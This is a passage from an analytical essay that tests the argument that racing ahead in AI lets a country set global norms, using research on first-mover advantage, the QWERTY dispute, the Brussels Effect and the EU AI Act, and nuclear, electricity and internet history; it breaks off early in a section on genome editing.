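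The early leaders' 28 per cent is almost the same as the share that the older studies attributed to pioneers. This supports the suspicion that many of the firms those studies counted as pioneers were early leaders that wrongly recalled being first. The older studies also left out pioneers that failed. This accounts for about half of the gap between the older and newer estimates, since surviving pioneers had an average share of 19 per cent.

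Golder and Tellis counted 3M as the pioneer of copying machines and Xerox, which arrived nine years later, as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery think Xerox pioneered a separate market for plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if every subcategory counts as a market, each leader becomes the pioneer of something and no evidence could disprove the theory. Both points are reasonable, and reclassifying one company would not change the overall result much.

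A more serious limitation is that market share is not profit. Some of the failed pioneers may have made good money before they left. A 1997 review of 66 statistical tests found that 54 supported a first-mover advantage. But according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* (2026), tests using market share were far more likely to give that result, and the advantage disappeared when the reviewers excluded those tests and some other doubtful design choices. A 2003 study of profits in the PIMS data had more mixed results. Pioneers earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that, which might satisfy a government that wanted a decade of influence.

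The effect of going first is also hard to separate from the effect of being a capable company. Capable companies may be more likely both to go first and to succeed, in which case hurrying would do little for less capable ones.

The telephone is the closest thing in the sample to a transformative technology, and its pioneer, Bell, did come to dominate, but only after settling a patent dispute with Western Union by paying 20 per cent of its revenue for 17 years. In personal computers the pioneer was MITS, which few people now remember. In the post-war markets a head start of about five years was usually not enough, and Anthropic hopes for one of 12 to 24 months. But AI developers, unlike makers of nappies, may be able to get their government to cut off a rival's supplies, and their products may help to design the next ones. The studies of firms are therefore good evidence that an early lead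 does not maintain itself, but they can't show that a state could not maintain one by force of law.

### When an early lead lasts

Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, proposed that the advantage of going first depends on how quickly the technology and the market change. When both change slowly, the pioneer has time to build up experience and attach customers to its product. When the technology changes quickly, the pioneer's knowledge goes out of date. When the market grows quickly, most customers are new and have no ties to any firm.

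Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, tested the idea on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries between 1998 and 2008. It is a good test because entry dates are clear, the records include operators that left the market, and every operator went through the same shift from second- to third-generation networks.

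The operators that entered first did better throughout. In 1999 their profit margin, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, was 33 percentage points higher than the followers' margin. By 2008 the gap was 11 points, almost entirely because the followers had improved. The gap in market share closed more slowly. In statistical models, the arrival of third-generation networks was associated with a smaller first-mover advantage in both share and profit, while market growth was associated with a smaller advantage only in share. The first movers kept their lead for a decade, but in an industry where companies need a government licence and few rivals can enter.

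In *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002) re-examined 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. Pioneers also did better where buyers wanted variety and worse where buyers cared mainly about quality. When buyers agree on how products rank, a follower only has to make a better one.

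Frontier AI models look unfavourable for a pioneer on all of these counts. The technology changes within months, the number of users is growing fast, and customers mostly agree about what makes a model better. Chips and data centres are more promising, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. This is an inference from studies of other industries, none of which included AI models.

Lieberman has become more sceptical of first-mover advantage over time. "On balance, first-movers don't do well," he told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026, although he still thinks being first is better in some circumstances. He says industry giants should probably be fast followers, while a small start-up has little choice but to pioneer something. He also thinks researchers underrate luck.

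Almost all of this work measures sales, profits and survival, so it concerns the third premise much more than the fourth and provides little evidence about rules. In *Entry Timing Strategies* (2013), Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez noted that researchers had overlooked how laws and other institutions affect the rewards of entering early. They suspected that strong market institutions weaken the advantage by encouraging companies to make compatible products, which makes it easier for customers to leave.

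### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

An early choice can outlast the company that made it. Economists call this path dependence, and the standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history David (1985) told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, by David's count the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter, rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the metal letter bars would jam less often. Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873. By the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 such machines, and rivals had designs that did not jam and more sensible keyboards. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

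David gave three reasons why QWERTY persisted. A keyboard is of little use without a typist who knows it, so machines and skills had to match. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase for employers, which made QWERTY a better choice for the next learner. Finally, it was expensive to retrain a typist but cheap to change a machine, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

He explained the role of chance with a model that the economist Brian Arthur and two colleagues had studied. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the second is red rises from one in two to two in three. In this simple version, the proportion of each colour settles at a value that nobody could have predicted. If the process favours the majority colour strongly enough, one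 colour eventually makes up practically the whole urn. The early draws have the most influence, and a colour can become dominant without being better in any way.

David also said that QWERTY was worse than the keyboard designed by August Dvorak. He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard soon gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining. He concluded that competition had pushed the industry into "standardization on the wrong system".

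The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this conclusion, most accessibly in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They had trouble finding the Navy study and eventually got a copy from an organisation that promoted the Dvorak keyboard. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak and became 75 per cent faster, while 18 who took further training on QWERTY became only 28 per cent faster. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which by itself cut that group's measured gain by almost half. In its report, the Navy also dismissed two earlier experiments as unfair tests. The Navy's leading expert on such studies was Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard and, according to a later researcher, ran the experiment himself.

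Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that being first often fails to lock in a technology. Sony's Beta video format came before VHS and lost to it. The operating system DOS replaced the earlier CP/M, and Windows then replaced DOS. Using a different approach, Kay (2013) reached a similar view of the keyboard in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finding that QWERTY and its French and German variants were efficient solutions to their original users' problems.

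The critics have the stronger case on the keyboard, since the main evidence that QWERTY was inferior is so poor. Their case does much less to weaken the general idea that early choices can persist. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that new railways have nearly always adopted the track width of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another, and that railway companies don't want to change unless their neighbours do. David had called his keyboard story "simply illustrative" and left open how often early choices persist in this way. In a later reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, he argued that critics had misread what the theory implies for government policy.

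Which keyboard was better hardly matters for the first-mover argument, because a government that wanted to lock in its own norms would accept an inferior standard as long as it was the government's own. It would need continuing control, which Remington did not get. Between 1895 and 1905 Remington's main rivals began offering the same keyboard, which the trade called "the Universal", on their own machines. The layout has lasted 150 years without giving Remington's successors any say over what people type.

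### Who wins in standards bodies

Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, make a similar distinction for countries. A country with better technology is ahead, but it leads only if it sets rules that others choose to accept. They use an example from athletics. Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter in history, but his competitors did not regard him as their leader. Sebastian Coe, who also won Olympic gold, went on to run the sport's governing body and changed how it worked. Similarly, countries can buy another country's equipment without following its vision. Huawei had cheap and capable 5G equipment, but the United States persuaded many other countries to ban it.

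This is a framework and an analysis of policy documents from 2016 to 2025, so it does not measure how often a technical lead turns into influence. In the Huawei case, American influence also rested on alliances and intelligence ties, which had little to do with who had the better network equipment.

The most direct evidence on standards bodies comes from *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. They studied the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write specifications for products, and the board that writes international accounting rules. They asked managers at companies in the United States and several European countries how early they heard about a proposed standard, how they tried to influence it and how often they succeeded.

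American companies did worse than European ones in setting international product standards, despite their technical strength. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how countries organise standard-setting at home. ISO and IEC give each country one seat. In Germany a single organisation gathers companies' views and takes them to the international committee, so German companies hear about proposals early and present a single position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards groups, and the body that represents them abroad coordinates them only loosely, so American companies often found out late. American companies had much more influence in accounting, where the United States has a single national rule-writer.

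In this account, speed matters in the standards committee. A company can shape the text by commenting while experts are still drafting it, but usually not if it waits for the formal vote. A country could be years ahead in a technology and still miss the drafting stage.

The comparison between product and accounting standards is the best part of the design, because it shows the same country doing well under one arrangement and badly under another. Its main weakness is that managers reported their own influence, much as managers in the PIMS database reported their own history. The surveys also predate China's recent efforts in standards bodies, and they cover agreements that most participants wanted to reach, whereas rival governments may not want a shared rule on military AI. A specification for measuring the accuracy of face recognition also does not settle whether the police may use the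 technology on a crowd.

Early regulatory approval does not guarantee success either. US regulators approved a colour television system from the broadcaster CBS in 1950, but existing black-and-white sets could not receive its programmes. Lieberman and Montgomery attribute the system's failure largely to this. Colour television became widespread only with a later RCA system that worked with the sets people already owned.

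### Rules from a bloc that trails in AI

The European Union is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that technological leaders write the rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of European regulations abroad without any treaty. She set out the theory, which has five conditions, in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*.

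1. The market is large, so companies do not want to leave it.
2. The regulator has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules.
3. The rules are strict, so a company that meets them usually meets everybody else's too.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Investors can move their money to another country to escape a rule.
5. It is cheaper for the company to follow one standard everywhere than to make different products for different markets.

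Governments may then copy the rules into their own law, sometimes because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to face the same costs.

Bradford's best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to customers around the world, and Brazil passed a similar law the same year. But Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, and the GDPR no longer covered them. The fifth condition held for Microsoft but not for Facebook, which had more to gain from treating its users differently.

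The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, almost half a century before the GDPR, and the world did not copy it. Market size and enforcement seem to have mattered much more than the date. The evidence for the Brussels Effect also suffers from survivorship bias, because it consists largely of case studies of rules that spread. Some rules did not. In 2012 the EU tried to charge airlines for the carbon emissions of whole flights to and from Europe, and it retreated after the United States, China and others objected.

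The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is a harder test than the GDPR because few frontier developers are European. Just Security's *It's Not Just Technology* (2023) described the EU as a "regulatory superpower" that was clearly behind in developing AI. The Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and places duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

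Some of the evidence so far supports Bradford. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it. So the EU has at least got the leading American laboratories to accept its procedures despite trailing in the technology, which the fourth premise gives no reason to expect. South Korea passed its own AI law in December 2024, with extra duties for high-impact systems.

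There is also evidence on the other side. Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it had decided not to release some of its models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. An AI company can withhold a model from one region much more easily than a carmaker can build a separate version of a car for it, so the fifth condition may be weak for AI. The Act has also weakened within the EU. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Companies and the American government had also been pressing for looser rules.

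Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has barely begun. Its ban on certain uses has applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine the makers of those models until August 2026. The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The GDPR was in force for years before anyone could judge how far it had changed companies' behaviour, so four months of these powers is too short a period to tell us much about the AI Act's effects.

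China had rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before the EU finished its AI Act. According to Just Security, the Chinese approach was gaining ground mainly in countries where China had also built digital infrastructure. This pattern fits the Action Plan's idea of spreading standards through exports better than the idea that regulating first brings an advantage.

None of these rules covers the whole competition. The AI Act applies to systems that companies sell or use in the EU, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Hegseth had those uses in mind when he said that speed wins, and they are the ones Anthropic fears most from an authoritarian government.

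## Historical cases: nuclear weapons, electricity and the internet

The best-known precedent for the first-mover argument is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It began as a race against Nazi Germany, and people who want a country to hurry with a new technology often cite it. Sceptics tend to cite electricity or the internet. The same four questions apply to all three cases: whether there was a race, whether speed decided it, how long the lead lasted and who set the norms.

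### The race against a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and scientists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard raised the alarm in America, and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain. This fear was the first motive for both countries' bomb projects. The historian Alex Wellerstein has traced on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog how the fear grew and faded.

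American scientists' fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942, as the American project was moving from research to production. In June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists knew what American physicists knew, and he already wanted the American work to go faster.

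He was right about what the Germans knew, but they expected a bomb to be harder to build than the Americans did. The same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). His armaments minister and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. It kept only a modest reactor research programme.

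The Allies found this out gradually.

- End of 1943: British intelligence, which had a spy in a German scientific publishing house, concluded that the programme was going nowhere. The leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was too easy to keep track of, and nobody seemed to be building the factories that a bomb would need.
- January 1944: General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to rely on it. He wanted an explanation for reports that Germany had enough raw material.
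- June 1944: Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States "had been in a serious race with Germany". In February he had used the present tense.
- November 1944: Alsos, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the invading armies, captured German research papers in Strasbourg.
- Spring 1945: Alsos seized the remaining laboratories, materials and scientists, which removed the last doubts.

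Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of Alsos, later called the Strasbourg papers "irrefutable" and noted that he had them eight months before the first American test. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his account. Wellerstein found that Goudsmit was less certain at the time and wanted more evidence.

By then the project had other purposes. The planners' target had shifted from Germany to Japan, which had no atomic bomb to deter. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves telling him over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat left that December and later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and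 others feared for their careers. He wrote that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

The race to build a bomb was real, or at least plausible, until the middle of 1942, after which only the United States was racing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. It argues that better intelligence could have made the project less necessary, freed 0.4 per cent of America's 1944 national income for other war production and delayed nuclear weapons everywhere. Nobody knows how long the delay would have lasted, because physicists in several countries already knew that a bomb was possible.

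The defence of the project is that a needless bomb would only waste money, whereas a German monopoly could have lost the Allies the war. That reasoning was strong in 1942, but Groves applied it in the same way in 1944, when the evidence had changed. Wellerstein observes that even a small chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything. Such an argument can be used indefinitely, since nobody can prove that a rival has no secret programme.

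### The American monopoly and the rules that followed

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American officials and scientists, who had earlier overestimated Germany's progress, had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed on its methods, so the rapid American program also sped up the Soviet one.

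The United States gained less power from its four-year nuclear monopoly than one might expect. As late as 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs. The Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe in those years and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Fear of the bomb may have kept Soviet troops from going further west, but nobody can show that they would have gone otherwise.

The United States also had the most to offer in exchange for rules while it held its nuclear monopoly. Early in 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written by a State Department committee, proposed that an international authority control the dangerous stages of nuclear work. The plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the report. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations,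 added swift penalties that no country could veto. He introduced it on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) describes the speech as the start of a revolutionary plan that failed.

The Soviet Union had reason to object, because the plan asked it to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would give up its own bombs later (*you need to know about the baruch plan*). Most members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan in December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which covers 1944 to 1951, found that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But this plan lacked the support of the one country that could build a bomb soon, and negotiations dragged on until the Soviet test. In 1972 the House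 Foreign Affairs Committee, in its study *The Baruch Plan*, was still looking for lessons from the failure to use in missile talks.

The American lead was one obstacle to an agreement. A country without the bomb would have had to stop its own work while the Americans kept their weapons and knowledge, and the Soviet Union could expect to escape this position by waiting. When everyone knows that a monopoly is temporary, the follower has a reason to delay any agreement until it has caught up.

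The rules that lasted came later. President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Drexel adds that the speech pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, by which time five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to get them and to accept inspections. In return, the countries that had them promised to share peaceful technology and to negotiate towards disarmament.

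The American and Soviet governments wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, but the idea came from Ireland, which had no nuclear programme and first raised it at the United Nations in 1958. The treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, whether or not it was first. China tested its first bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States, and has the same status under the treaty. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

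Two facts from the nuclear case best support the first-mover argument. The first is that the United States did not use its monopoly on the bomb to attack the Soviet Union, and it is hard to be as confident that Hitler or Stalin would have held back in the same position. The second is that for about two decades the United States was the main supplier of enriched uranium to reactors outside the communist world, so it could make inspections a condition of sale. That influence came from being ahead in a large and difficult industry, and it lasted much longer than the monopoly on the bomb.

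### A missile gap that ran the other way

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Many Americans came to believe that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

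American agencies disagreed about its size. A top-secret memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists their 1960 forecasts. The table compares these with the intelligence agencies' new estimate of September 1961, made after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to fire | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
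| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, later wrote that the 1961 estimate had counted four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. The estimate's text in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives 10 to 25 launchers, but includes the possibility that the Soviet Union might be able to fire only a token salvo from a few of them. Either number would have put the United States ahead.

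*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's study for the CIA's historical programme, blames the overestimate of Soviet missiles on Soviet secrecy and boasting, thin intelligence and self-interest. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, made the highest estimates. Eisenhower's political opponents used leaked figures against him. Eisenhower also stopped spy flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, partly to avoid provoking Moscow. Like Groves, analysts had to prove an absence, in their case of missiles across a huge country. The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined.

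Bird and Bird conclude that the missile gap had favoured the United States by 1961 and probably since 1959. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM first, but that model was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders waited for a better one. The United States started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957, and it was the first to deploy its missiles in large numbers.

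The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls this a mistaken sprint and argues that better intelligence could have delayed the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. But the Soviet Union was a real rival, and the 1961 estimate also counted 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. American confidence was also useful during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when the United States learned that Khrushchev had been bluffing, though that confidence came at least as much from the satellites as from the missiles.

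This kind of mistake is easier to make with software. The Bulletin cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warned that a country could fake advances in AI and lead others to spend heavily pursuing abilities that nobody has. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, which they could not do with a Soviet missile, but they cannot test what an army or a laboratory keeps secret.

### Electricity and the countries that used it

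Inventors and companies raced over electricity. Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse fought over whether the United States should use direct or alternating current. But governments had less to race for, because the gains came slowly and in places that nobody had predicted. At first, factories replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The big improvements came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the factory to suit the work.

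In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a theory of national power on delays like this one. He argued against the "leading sector" theory, which holds that countries rise by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries and earning near-monopoly profits from them. A government that believes this theory will try to invent first and stop its inventions from leaking.

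Ding thinks that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, matters more than being first to develop it. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. After such a technology appears, companies need decades to learn how to use it. The country with the broadest supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt it benefits most. Ding calls the schools and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

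Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it spread machinery across many trades, with help from mechanics' institutes that taught working people at night. In the second, Germany was famous for its chemists and chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts widely and by spreading basic chemical processes across more industries than Germany did. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. But American companies used computers in more parts of the economy, helped by new university degrees in computer science, and productivity jumped in the 1990s. Ding also compared a larger group of countries and linked software engineering skills to computer use.

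Five scholars debated the book with Ding in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. David Kang argued that Japan had little chance of overtaking the United States anyway, because it had only about a third as many people. Ding replied that the proportion was about half, which is closer to the census figures. He added that Japan's output per person had reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its whole economy 71 per cent, while China's economy is now at about 65 per cent. Japan's challenge was therefore serious, but Kang was still partly right, because Japan would have needed to be about twice as productive per person as the United States to match its total output. Its failure to do so is weak evidence for any theory about technology. The same problem applies less strongly to Germany, since the United States in 1900 had more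 people and far more land and resources.

Daniel Drezner raised the more practical difficulty that a general-purpose technology is easy to identify a century later, but a government has to choose now, and the rewards may arrive long after its leaders have left office. Ding answered that researchers can already measure how widely a new technology's vocabulary appears across different classes of patents, and that even short-sighted governments can avoid harmful choices such as turning away foreign students who would become engineers. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked how to tell in advance which institutions work, since Ding mostly infers this from the countries that succeeded. They also wondered whether AI might break the pattern by replacing workers instead of depending on their skills.

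Wei and Solingen mention the objection that most helps the first-mover argument, which is that a country with an early monopoly may also be better placed to spread the technology. Britain fits this well, since it both invented and spread much of the machinery of the first industrial revolution. Japan is their counterexample, and Germany is another. If Ding is broadly right, speed is most useful in training people and reorganising work, and cutting the tests on the next invention does little to help with either. Ding thinks the United States is well placed to spread AI and that its policymakers worry too much about leaks to China.

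Exporters of electrical equipment left technical standards behind, but nobody gained a say over how other countries used electricity. In the 1890s Tokyo bought generators from Germany and Osaka bought them from the United States, which is why eastern Japan still runs on 50 hertz and western Japan on 60. The split has been a nuisance to Japan ever since, but it has never given Germany or the United States any influence there.

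### Scott Alexander's exceptions

The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader claim in his Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a reply to people who oppose slowing AI because China might win. He argued that winning means little if AI is a normal transformative technology. Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich, but every developed country now has electricity, cars and computers, and being first did not decide which countries were powerful.

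Alexander goes a little too far. Ding argues that the second industrial revolution helped the United States replace Britain as the leading economy. Both agree that the inventor's country gains no special advantage, but Alexander writes as if no country gained one.

He allows several exceptions. A new weapon can matter a great deal in the middle of a war. The atomic bomb also mattered because it was what he calls a binary technology, meaning a country either had it or had only ordinary bombs. He expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber instead, whose rivals were slightly less stealthy planes. A developer two years behind would have somewhat worse AI, and could make progress by stealing. The remaining exceptions are an AI that improves itself so fast that a few months' lead becomes enormous, and a race in which only one side knows how to make AI safe.

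From these he argues that, on either of two views of AI, the race does not justify ignoring safety. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology has no decisive race to win and can wait for safety work, while someone who thinks AI could transform the world overnight should worry most about whether it will do what people want.

The dilemma leaves out a middle case. AI could spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did and still give a few months' advantage in one dangerous field, such as finding flaws in an enemy's computer systems, which is what Anthropic fears. That would be closer to his wartime exception. His confidence that rivals can steal the technology also depends on what there is to steal. Spies copied the design of the bomb, but rivals have been much slower to copy the factories that make the most advanced chips. How much worse a model two years behind would be depends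 on how quickly models are improving, which the history of stealth bombers does not show.

### The internet

The internet began as a Pentagon-funded research network, which sent its first message in 1969. In the 1970s, the American engineers Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the protocols, the shared technical rules that let separate networks exchange data. These protocols break every message into packets and pass them along regardless of their contents. A new network could join without permission from any central authority. Drexel traces this openness to the designers' libertarian principles.

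There was competition, but not the kind proponents of speed have in mind. In the 1980s European governments, and for a while the American government, backed rival protocols from the International Organization for Standardization. Cerf and Kahn's protocols were already working and free to use while the official ones were still passing through committees. This is good evidence that an early working product can beat a later rival with stronger official backing. The advantage lasted, and nearly every network today, including China's, uses the American protocols.

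The values did not spread with the protocols. In 2000 President Clinton joked that China's attempts to control the internet were like trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall". China succeeded by controlling what the protocols leave open. Traffic from abroad enters the country through a small number of state-controlled gateways, where equipment blocks forbidden addresses and searches for forbidden words. Inside the country, websites need licences, companies must delete what the censors dislike, and users have to register under their real names. Chinese companies built substitutes for the foreign services that the government kept out. China did all this without changing the packets or redesigning the network.

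Drexel blames American passivity as well as Chinese determination. He argues that the United States had unusual influence over the development of China's internet but used it to make declarations about digital rights, while American companies supplied the technology. He thinks firmer diplomacy might have produced a different result, and that restraining those companies would at least have slowed the censors. The claim about delay is more plausible, because the Chinese government cared more about control than about any foreign supplier, and its own engineers soon became good enough to manage without one.

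Outside China, American influence has been large and long-lasting. It has worked through three channels.

- Protocols. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards group that grew out of American government research, still maintain the core rules. Any country's engineers may take part.
- Companies. American firms run the search engines, social networks and cloud services that most people outside China use. Their rules on speech affect what billions of people see. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data American agencies obtained through those firms.
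- Governance bodies. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, has managed the system of website names since 1998. It worked under a contract with the American government until 2016, when the government let the contract lapse.

Most of the practical influence comes from the companies, which arrived long after the protocols. A British scientist at a European laboratory in Geneva invented the World Wide Web, which made the internet popular, and the laboratory gave it away in 1993. Google entered internet search late. The American advantage therefore came from repeated successes in a large home market with plenty of investors, and a single early win in 1969 would not have produced it.

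This influence also has limits. The EU's data protection law binds American firms in Europe. At a UN conference in Dubai in 2012, the United States could not stop 89 countries from signing a telecommunications treaty that it rejected because it feared more government control of the internet.

Even so, the internet is the case that best supports the first-mover argument. An open design became the default, and a government that wanted something else had to pay for it. China could afford an enormous censorship apparatus and had a domestic market big enough to support its own companies. Many smaller countries could not do the same, so their citizens got a fairly open internet. That protection is weakening, as China now exports its tools for control to other autocracies, according to Drexel. The protection also depended on the engineers having clear values and building them in early, and there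 is no sign that they had to rush to do so.

### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Three cases are very few, and writers choose them because they are famous. Adding others could change the conclusion either way. Germany began the large-scale use of poison gas in April 1915, but its advantage was short. Britain replied with gas five months later, and the countries that met in Geneva in 1925 agreed to ban its use. Being first in satellite navigation, by contrast, gave the United States real control over how the world used the technology. The American system had no reliable civilian rival for years, and until 2000 the United States deliberately made the public signal less accurate than the military one. That control also persuaded Europe and China to build their own systems.

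A writer can also make a lead look short or long by choosing which part of the technology to measure. The American nuclear lead lasted four years for the fission bomb. For the hydrogen bomb it lasted less than a year, on the most generous reading of the Soviet test of August 1953, which counts it as a hydrogen bomb. In the supply of reactor fuel, the lead lasted much longer.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened otherwise. Historians can show that Germany was not building a bomb, but they cannot observe a world in which the United States held back and another country built one first. Restraint also leaves few records. If a government considered a dangerous technology and quietly dropped it, and no rival took it up, there was no race to write about. The recorded cases are therefore mostly races, which makes racing look more normal, and perhaps more necessary, than it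 was.

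## Genome editing: what happened after someone went first

Biologists have sometimes publicly stopped work, so restraint is better documented in genetics than in weapons research. Several people in the field also went ahead while others held back. Some did so decades ago, long enough to see whether going first gave them a say over what others did, as the fourth premise claims.

In heritable genome editing, a scientist injects an editing tool into a newly fertilised egg in a laboratory dish, or into an egg along with the sperm. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA to guide a protein to a matching stretch of DNA. The protein cuts the DNA, and the cell's attempt to repair the cut disables or changes the gene. If the edit works before the egg first divides, every cell of the future child carries it, including the cells that will become eggs or sperm. Somatic editing changes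 only some cells of a patient who has already been born, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. British and American regulators approved the first somatic CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023.

### He Jiankui's attempt to set an example

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells, because people born without a working copy tend to resist infection. The twin girls born in 2018 came from this project, as did a third child born in 2019.

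The medical case was weak. Clinics could already keep HIV away from embryos by washing the father's sperm. One twin still had a normal copy of the CCR5 gene, and the changes in both girls differed from the natural mutation. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Beyond Huxley's World*, adds that disabling CCR5 appears to make people more vulnerable to other infections, such as West Nile virus and influenza.

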